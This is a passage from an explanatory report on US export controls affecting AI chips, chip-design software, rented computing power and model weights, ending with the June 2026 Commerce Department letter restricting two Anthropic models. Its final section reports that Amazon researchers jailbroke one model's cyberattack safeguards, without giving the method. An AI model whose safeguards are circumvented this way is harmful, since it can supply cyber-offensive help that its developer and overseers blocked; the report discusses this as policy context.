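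Holding back on new listings is defensible. The legal standard covers foreign policy as well as national security, and it permits a listing without requiring one. The committee's procedure also gives the President the final decision. China supplies rare earths that American weapons and car factories need, and a government could sensibly decide that maintaining that supply matters more than listing 100 companies this year.

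The defence is weaker for companies that officials have already judged to be security risks, because American suppliers can keep selling them ordinary products without a licence and without knowing about the judgement. Before the June report, exporters had some reason to think that a Chinese company not on the list had not alarmed the US government, but they can no longer assume that.

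## When does an unlisted product or buyer still need a licence?

A seller can break US export law by selling an ordinary product to an unlisted buyer if it knows that the buyer plans a restricted use. Most of these catch-all controls are in part 744 of the EAR. The US government first wrote them to stop weapons programmes from buying everyday goods, and BIS has since extended them to supercomputers, chip factories and the training of AI models.

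### Weapons, armies and military intelligence

A weapons programme buys many things that no government could sensibly put on a control list, such as pumps, valves and steel. In December 1990, while Iraq was occupying Kuwait, the US government announced that exporters would need a licence for any product they knew was going to such a programme. In October 2001, the main end-use sections of *Part 744* covered nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear engines for ships. US allies also have catch-all laws.

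The weapons sections still cover everything subject to the EAR. The chemical and biological weapons section applies worldwide, the nuclear section exempts a list of trusted countries, and the missile section mainly concerns Country Group D:4.

In 2007, BIS added military uses in China to the uses that can require a licence. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* may require a licence if an exporter knows that a product is for a "military end use" in one of seven countries, including China and Russia, or for a "military end user" from one of them. Military end use means building a product into a military item, or using it to help make, run or repair one. Military end users include armed forces, national police and companies whose work is intended to support military end uses. The section covers everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus,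 but for China it covers only the products in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, which range from depleted uranium to many ordinary chips.

BIS says that its Military End-User List is incomplete, so a company in Chengdu can be a military end user even if BIS has never named it, and the seller has to determine whether it is one. The exception is Chinese military end users outside China, which count only if they are on the list.

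In January 2021, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) created a stricter control for military intelligence. The control covers everything subject to the EAR. *§ 744.22* names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as the Chinese example. BIS reviews applications for China under both sections with a presumption of denial.

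### Supercomputers and chip factories

In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to computing, on the grounds that advanced chips and supercomputers help China modernise its military. It set out the controls in *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use*. Besides the headquarters requirement described earlier, the section covers three kinds of use in Macau and the D:5 countries.

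A seller needs a licence for certain chips and computers if it knows they will help build, run or repair a supercomputer. Many of these products are otherwise only lightly controlled.

For factories that make advanced chips, the control covers everything subject to the EAR, including American-made clean-room gloves. If the seller knows that a factory makes chips but doesn't know whether they are advanced, it still needs a licence for production equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category. This is an exception, because a catch-all control normally does not apply when the seller lacks such knowledge. Chip design software also needs a licence if the seller knows that someone will use it to design an advanced chip for production in Macau or a D:5 country. Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production unless they change the chip's technology level.

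The section also covers companies that make chipmaking equipment. An American supplier needs a licence to send them any product on the Commerce Control List for use in making that equipment. It also needs a licence to sell a part to a foreign manufacturer that will first build it into something else, if it knows the result is going to one of these companies.

| Use or user | Products covered | Where |
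|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons | Everything subject to the EAR | Varies by weapon |
| Military | For China, a list of products; for Russia and Belarus, everything subject to the EAR | Seven countries |
| Military intelligence | Everything subject to the EAR | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several others |
| Supercomputers | Certain chips, computers and components | Macau and D:5 |
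| Advanced chip factories | Everything subject to the EAR | Macau and D:5 |
| Makers of chipmaking equipment | Everything on the Commerce Control List | Macau and D:5, and some production elsewhere by companies based there |

BIS normally reviews applications under § 744.23 with a presumption of denial for companies based in China. It presumes approval for a factory in China whose owner is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries.

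### What Americans may not do

All these controls apply only to products subject to the EAR, so they would not stop an American engineer from helping a Chinese weapons laboratory using only Chinese equipment. Section 744.6 therefore restricts "US persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires a US person to get a licence to "support" the weapons uses above or military intelligence in the restricted countries. Support includes shipping foreign goods that are outside the EAR, arranging for someone else to ship them, and any contract, service or employment that the person knows may help. An American programmer in Dubai would need a licence to improve an AI model for Chinese military intelligence, even if the model used Chinese chips.

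In 2022 BIS extended this to chip factories. Unusually, it used the regulation itself to notify all US persons that certain work for Chinese chipmakers could support weapons of mass destruction and so needed a licence. The work is authorising, delivering or servicing foreign products for factories that make advanced chips. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

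BIS later excluded individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, as long as no Chinese company holds a majority stake in the employer. An American at ASML can now service a machine in Shanghai under this section if the Dutch government allows the work, but an American employed by a Chinese chipmaker still needs a licence. The exclusion depends on whom the person is working for, so a freelancer may use it for a Dutch client but not for a Chinese one. Clerical work, such as preparing invoices, is also exempt.

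In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed changes including wider limits on US persons and a new category of "military-support" end users. Two years later, § 744.6 still covered only weapons, military intelligence and chipmaking.

### Knowledge and red flags

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately disregards or avoids the facts. The regulations don't specify a percentage for "high". Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) notes that three BIS documents of 13 May 2025 on AI chips all depend on the high-probability part of the definition.

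A red flag is a fact that should make a seller suspicious. It does not prohibit the sale, but the seller must look into it before shipping. If the suspicion remains, the seller should hold off on the sale or apply for a licence. BIS calls deliberately avoiding such information "self-blinding", as when a sales manager tells staff not to ask where the servers are going.

One of the May documents, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven red flags for AI chips. They include a buyer with a home address who orders more chips than one person could use, a company with almost no online presence, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers. Another is a company that rents out computing power but will not say whether its users are headquartered in China.

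BIS also recommends that sellers check when the buyer was founded and who owns it, get a signed statement of the end use, and preferably visit the data centre or use an independent auditor. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra attention. That is enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s, so a single mistake could give a Chinese developer a large training cluster.

Some of the flags apply to much of the industry. The first is that a customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022. ChatGPT came out the following month, and many companies that now buy these chips had no reason to want them earlier. The flag is a reasonable prompt for a seller to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence that the seller knew about a diversion.

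### Training models for Chinese companies

Another of the May documents, BIS's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025) Circuits, applies these controls to AI training. BIS identifies three situations that may require a licence:

- A company exports AI chips to a data centre that it knows will train models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
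- A data centre that already has the chips starts to use them for such training. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.
- A US person helps with such training.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the licence requirement also depends on knowledge that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training a shopping assistant for a retailer in Beijing, for example, does not meet that condition.

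In the hypothetical sale to a Malaysian data centre, the second situation matters most. If the data centre takes on a Chinese customer a year after delivery and knows that the model is for military intelligence, it needs a licence. The US seller has no new export to license, although it could be liable if it knew about the plan from the start.

BIS asks companies to go further than this licence requirement. Its industry guidance suggests that a rental company attest that it does no training for companies based in D:5 countries, whatever the model is for. BIS also warns that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses, even if they broke no rule. A data centre operator that wants to keep buying American chips therefore has a reason to turn away lawful Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule has since added a separate section,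 § 744.24, on remote access to chips.

### Dealing in goods that someone exported unlawfully

Most export rules apply to whoever ships the product, but General Prohibition Ten also applies to people who deal with it afterwards. If they know that someone has exported a product in breach of the EAR, or is about to, they may not buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service it. If smugglers take an H200 server to Shenzhen, for example, a technician from Singapore who knows its history may not repair it, and a bank that knows may not finance it.

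BIS's third May document, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), applied this to AI chips designed in China and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors.

1. The chips meet the 3A090 thresholds.
2. The designer probably used US software, or the factory used equipment based on US technology, so a foreign direct product rule probably applies.
3. Someone therefore probably needed a licence to send the design to the factory and to send the finished chips back. The involvement of Huawei, or of another company with the relevant Entity List footnote, may also have required one.
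4. Unless BIS granted those licences, making the chips probably broke the EAR.
5. Anyone who uses the chips while aware of that probability risks breaking General Prohibition Ten.

BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licences exist. It will not act against someone who obtains a chip only to analyse what it can do.

The last step in the argument has the widest effect. A data centre operator in Riyadh may know nothing about how Huawei makes its chips, but reading the guidance makes it aware of what BIS considers a high probability. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the guidance as passing BIS's knowledge on to industry, and notes that the May documents are not regulations. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concludes that the guidance in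 effect requires a licence for any use of the chips.

BIS's factual case is plausible, since TSMC appears to have made many Huawei dies through Sophgo and Chinese factories still rely on foreign machines. But BIS published no evidence about particular chips, and a user accused of a violation could contest each step that is only probable. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, notes that BIS addressed its warning to companies everywhere. BIS can hardly enforce it inside China, so in practice the warning affects data centres elsewhere that might buy from Huawei but also want American chips. They face pressure from China too, because its commerce ministry said that month that anyone who helped to carry out the US measure could be breaking Chinese law.

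### Is-informed letters

BIS can also impose a licence requirement that applies whatever the seller knows about its customers. Several sections of part 744 allow it to "inform" a company that specified exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the product will go to a restricted use. Only a senior BIS official, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, can give or direct such a notice. The official may do so by telephone but must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still follow the ordinary catch-all controls.

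A letter can concern a single customer. According to a Department of Justice court document, BIS wrote to Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, in November 2021 about a Chinese customer known as CSCC. BIS had concluded there was a risk that CSCC would act as a front for China's National University of Defense Technology. The letter restricted Cadence more than seven months before BIS added CSCC to the Entity List in June 2022, where other exporters could see the name.

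BIS has also used letters to require licences for whole product lines. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, and BIS published its chip rule two months later. In July 2023 the government extended the licence requirement to certain customers elsewhere, including in some Middle Eastern countries.

### The H20 letter

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside 3A090, but the supercomputer control could still apply because it covers weaker chips. The H20 reportedly performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so around 4,500 H20s placed close enough together would reach the 200 petaflops in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes a group that believed Tencent, the Chinese technology company, had already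 installed H20s in a facility that probably broke this control. Even if the group was right, a seller would have needed a licence only if it knew the chips were meant for that facility.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement applied to China and the other D:5 countries, and to companies headquartered there. It also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two, so a small redesign would not have avoided it. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. TrendForce reported that the Commerce Department announced similar requirements for AMD's MI308.

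The H20 licence requirement looks like a broad use of BIS's power under section 744.23. That section allows BIS to require a licence for a "specific export" to "a certain end-user", but the H20 requirement covered every buyer in a group of countries. It worked much like a new control-list entry that applied to one company.

Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

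The government eased the restriction by granting licences from August 2025, but the H20 still needed a licence. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* of August 2026 attributes the company's failure to sell its H20 stock to Chinese restrictions. The later H200 licences have also led to few sales, with shipments making up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its most recent quarter.

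### The chip-design software letters

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens supply most chip-design software. On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence for design software and technology under two lightly controlled entries, 3D991 and 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according to the company's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*.

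Under § 744.23, design software for China already needed a licence if the seller knew it would be used for an advanced chip to be made there. The letters covered software for any chip, including one for a washing machine, regardless of what the seller knew. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called this approach novel.

Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that Synopsys had stopped taking new orders in China. Cadence kept its forecasts but called the requirements complex and asked BIS to clarify them.

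On 2 July BIS withdrew the letters with immediate effect, and Synopsys began restoring its Chinese customers' access. BIS also lifted restrictions it had placed on energy companies by letter, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The United States and China had reached a trade understanding in June, after a dispute over Chinese exports of rare earths. The letters make more sense as pressure in the trade talks, because BIS had described all these software sales as an unacceptable military risk, and it is hard to see what could have removed that risk in 40 days.

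### Do the benefits justify the costs?

Catch-alls can reach products that regulators did not foresee when they wrote a control list. Nvidia could design the H20 around a published formula, but BIS could still require a licence for it by sending the company a letter. Letters also leave buyers little time to stockpile. When BIS restricted the A100 and H100 by letter in August 2022, Nvidia had to stop unlicensed sales at once, while officials were still finishing the public rule.

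A letter's speed advantage is smaller than it looks, however, because BIS can also publish an interim final rule that takes effect immediately. BIS could have sent a letter about the H20 from the start, but it waited until Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth. Most of the delay must have come from deciding what to do, and a faster procedure would not have shortened that.

The main drawback of these letters is that BIS does not normally publish them. Outsiders learned of the H20 and software restrictions largely because listed companies must tell their investors about large losses. A private company might disclose nothing. A competitor that has not received a letter can keep selling a similar product, possibly without knowing that BIS considers it dangerous. In June 2026, the government also issued a directive to a single AI developer, Anthropic.

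The public cannot comment on a BIS letter, so only the recipient can point out that it is unclear. BIS often issues rules without seeking comment first, but people can still respond once a rule is out. Comments on the October 2022 rule led BIS to simplify the chip entry.

The controls that depend on what the seller knows are public, but they are weakest against a buyer who lies, because the seller's information comes mainly from the buyer. A careful seller also finds more red flags, so it may lose the order to a competitor that asked fewer questions. BIS can punish deliberate ignorance, but proving it is harder than proving that a chip exceeds a numerical limit.

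Companies also tend to do more than the law requires, since refusing a customer is cheaper than defending a criminal case. BIS may welcome some of this caution for AI chips, because even a harmless-looking customer can resell them, but the caution is harder to justify for ordinary design software. In its May 2026 filing, Nvidia argued that complex controls encourage foreign customers to remove American chips from their products. Nvidia has an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but foreign customers do have that incentive.

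Letters are easiest to defend as a stopgap before a public rule, which is how BIS used them in 2022. But BIS has not followed the H20 letter with a new threshold in 3A090, and it withdrew the software letters without replacing them. If each letter lapsed after six months unless BIS published an equivalent rule, BIS could still act immediately, and other companies would eventually learn what was restricted and why.

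## Can renting chips in a foreign data centre require a licence?

Until November 2026, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it would have needed a licence to buy. It can still rent small amounts, but if it rents more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, the data centre or its suppliers may now need a licence.

### Why renting was not exporting

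In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and adds that BIS took a similar view of software. BIS did not consider it an export when a company let foreigners run a program on its US server, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

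This is because the EAR's definition of an export depends on something crossing a border. When an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Johor, data and results travel between the two cities, but the chips stay in Johor.

The opinions mattered much more once BIS restricted AI chips. From November 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy H100s, but a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy them without one and rent them to that subsidiary. BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered such rentals only if the supplier knew that the customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A rented H100 trains a model as fast as one the company owns, although renting is less secure because the data centre can end the contract.

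### What the new section covers

The November 2026 rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country.

This test depends on where the customer is based, not where the data centre is, so a data centre in Norway that rents chips to Tencent could be covered. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

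As elsewhere in the EAR, a supplier that is aware something is highly probable has "knowledge" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or D:5 countries. This check is broader than the licence test. A start-up run from Singapore with a Chinese minority investor may not trigger the licence requirement, but the supplier is still expected to find out about the investor.

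According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 covers the chips in 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, the computers in 4A090, the matching ".z" products, and associated software and technology. It does not cover chips outside those entries, such as the H20. A Malaysian data centre could therefore in principle install large numbers of H20s for a Chinese customer without a licence under that section, even though the H20 is good at running models.

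The de minimis limit is zero here, so a Taiwanese company that puts H100s into its own server, or into a prefabricated data centre worth many times as much, can't argue that the American content is too small for US export controls to apply.

### How many chips are 12,000,000 TPP?

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. For the H100 and the newer B200, the sums are:

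12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3 B200s

| Chip | TPP | Smallest number over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would cross the threshold with the fifth rack. This is a small installation by industry standards. A site with 759 H100s needs roughly one megawatt of power, a tenth of the size at which BIS, in its 2025 guidance, asked sellers to take extra care.

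A cluster of 758 chips is still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. It used 2,048 chips and finished in about two months. The same work would take about five months with 758 chips. The threshold therefore slows a developer of that size more than it stops one, but it rules out the largest training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips.

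BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing chips between them. Suppose a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the two are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the control applies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

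It is less clear whether an operator must add together different customers' use. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data centre could serve ten Chinese start-ups with 500 H100s each if each customer's use is counted separately, but even two would exceed the limit if their use is combined.

### The recommender exception and licence review

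Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS exempted them because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters because some of China's largest technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, depend on such systems and need many chips to run them.

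A licence requirement for rented chips will be difficult to enforce. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and a data-centre operator that provides only the servers may not see which program is running. The operator could ask the customer for a signed statement or monitor the customer's workloads, though many customers would resist monitoring.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial for sales of the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of using H200s in a Malaysian-owned data centre than in its own data centre abroad. The policy may be milder because an independent operator can cut the customer off if BIS asks.

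### New customers and existing ones

The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, because BIS treats this as an in-country transfer.

Suppose the Malaysian data centre in the invented sale from the beginning received its 2,000 H100s lawfully and had no Chinese customers. It then rents 500 of them to a company in Beijing. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. A few months later the customer asks for 300 more. That would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so the data centre must get a licence before it agrees. The American seller does not need one if it knew nothing of the plan when it shipped the chips. An operator that bought its servers second-hand has the same duty as the data centre, even though it took no part in the original export.

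Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS would have only four weeks to change the threshold before the licence deadline.

### Why BIS controls the chips and not the service

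BIS wants its rules on remote access to match those on physical shipments, and calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters requirement (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That fairly describes the aim, since a ban on buying chips achieves little if renting them is easy. But the headquarters requirement depends on who receives a chip, whereas § 744.24 depends on who benefits from the chip's calculations.

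The rule requires a licence for supplying the chips or putting them to a new use, but the rental itself is still not an export. Some news summaries, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), wrongly describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position without fully overturning it. Regulating an end use of chips let BIS rely on powers it already had and leave the 2009 opinion formally in place.

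This approach leaves several gaps, the most surprising of which concerns data centres in the United States. If Nvidia sells chips to an operator in Virginia, the sale is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which can take place only in a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, although the American operator would still need a licence to support military intelligence or weapons work. The US government can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to stop, which it cannot do in Johor.

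A Chinese company can also rent chips from several unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at each. This works poorly for training one large model, because training needs fast connections between all the chips. It works much better for running finished models, since each site can serve different users independently.

The third gap concerns data centres that already have Chinese customers. If such a data centre makes no changes and needs no more chips, it is hard to identify an export or transfer for BIS to license. This may be why BIS uses the rule to threaten these operators with future restrictions. The threat is serious for a growing company, which will want the next generation of Nvidia chips, but much less serious for one that plans to use its current servers until they wear out.

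Section 744.24 also covers "indirect" access, and it is uncertain how far this extends to companies that send questions to a model running on someone else's chips.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

BIS also made statements in the rule about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". The dispute matters because BIS can penalise operators for providing that access only if it was illegal at the time.

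The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a strong defence. In Wiley's view, US export controls before November 2026 did not bar data centres from providing remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have a counter-argument in the wording of the older headquarters requirement, which it describes as covering chips exported "for" companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. If a Malaysian operator ordered 5,000 chips because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them for their entire working life, BIS could argue that the chips were for that company from the start. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider whose Chinese customers change over time. BIS would also hardly have needed a new section if it had believed that the older rule covered rentals in general.

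### First reactions

Nvidia responded by telling Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). One executive complained to the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence (reported in *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*, AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). By early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and reported that banks had paused related loans.

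Not all of this can be attributed to the remote-access control. On the same day, BIS began to require licences for AI chip shipments to these four countries and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. The figure also combines cancelled business with delayed business, some of which may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

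SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and run their finished models abroad. This is plausible because they can easily spread the work of running models across small sites. Moving training back would increase their demand for chips inside China, whether from Huawei, licensed H200 sales or smugglers.

The affected governments have been cautious in public. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, 2026,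 *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, warns that projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk. But Malaysian operators can't easily replace Nvidia's chips, so open defiance would probably hurt the country more than losing some Chinese tenants.

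BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS must now interpret and license under a text that other officials drafted, which may partly explain the lack of guidance. The rule also came out during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) notes that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

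### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control remote access to a product as it controls exports. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if the data centre already has all the chips it needs.

The House of Representatives first passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It does not appear to have become law, and it will have to be reintroduced if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

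The November rule has made the bill less urgent, but a statute would be harder for a later administration to undo and would give BIS firmer legal ground. The main objection to the bill is its breadth. Cloud companies serve millions of customers who can start using a server within minutes, and a licence requirement for access could force the companies to investigate many customers who pose no risk. BIS could limit that burden by setting a high threshold like the one in § 744.24, but the bill would largely leave that choice to the agency.

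## Can an AI model be placed under export control?

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and US export law has long covered some files. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before foreigners could use two models that stayed on their developer's servers. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

### Software, technology and published information

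The EAR cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint for a chip. Software comes as source code, which programmers write and read, or object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule covers controlled source code but not object code.

Model weights fit awkwardly into these categories. They are numbers produced by training, so no programmer wrote them, and nobody can read them as an engineer reads a blueprint. They are still the most valuable part of a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and that reverse engineering these may be much easier than training new weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

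Under section 734.7 of the EAR, software and technology count as "published" if, for example, they are in a public library or on a website where anyone can download them. Published material is normally not subject to the EAR, so a developer that posts its weights online for everyone needs no licence from BIS, even though people in China can download them. Some "open" models come with terms that limit who may use them or pass them on, so it is debatable whether they count as published.

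BIS wrote this exclusion and can narrow it. Since 2020, for example, certain files for 3D-printing guns have stayed subject to the EAR even after being posted online. BIS has made no such exception for model weights.

### The entry for model weights

BIS first put model weights on the Commerce Control List through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

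A developer could estimate its total like this:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs often achieve about 40 percent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about five months. The 759 H100s that now trigger the control on rented computing power would take more than ten years. DeepSeek's V3 would have been far below the threshold, since its 2.8 million chip-hours would come to only about a fifth of it even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit speed throughout.

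The entry applied only to closed weights, which the developer does not publish. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a buyer could download the more powerful one.

The rule required a licence worldwide, with exceptions for some companies and countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security saw some risk of theft even if a trusted company held the weights in an allied country. It accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, but wanted them to do so only under strict security.

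BIS never enforced entry 4E091 and removed it from the list in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. A compute threshold would also have become less effective over time, because better training methods let developers build stronger models with fewer operations.

In the hypothetical sale to Malaysia, the control applies to the chips. Since the removal, no control-list entry for weights requires a licence if the Chinese customer trains a model there and downloads the weights to China.

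### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic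 had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

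- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR.** BIS can inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code**, part of the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, in a story carried by the Miami Herald.

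The letter mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but Lutnick did not explain what such agencies might do with the models or what evidence he had.

### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

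Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

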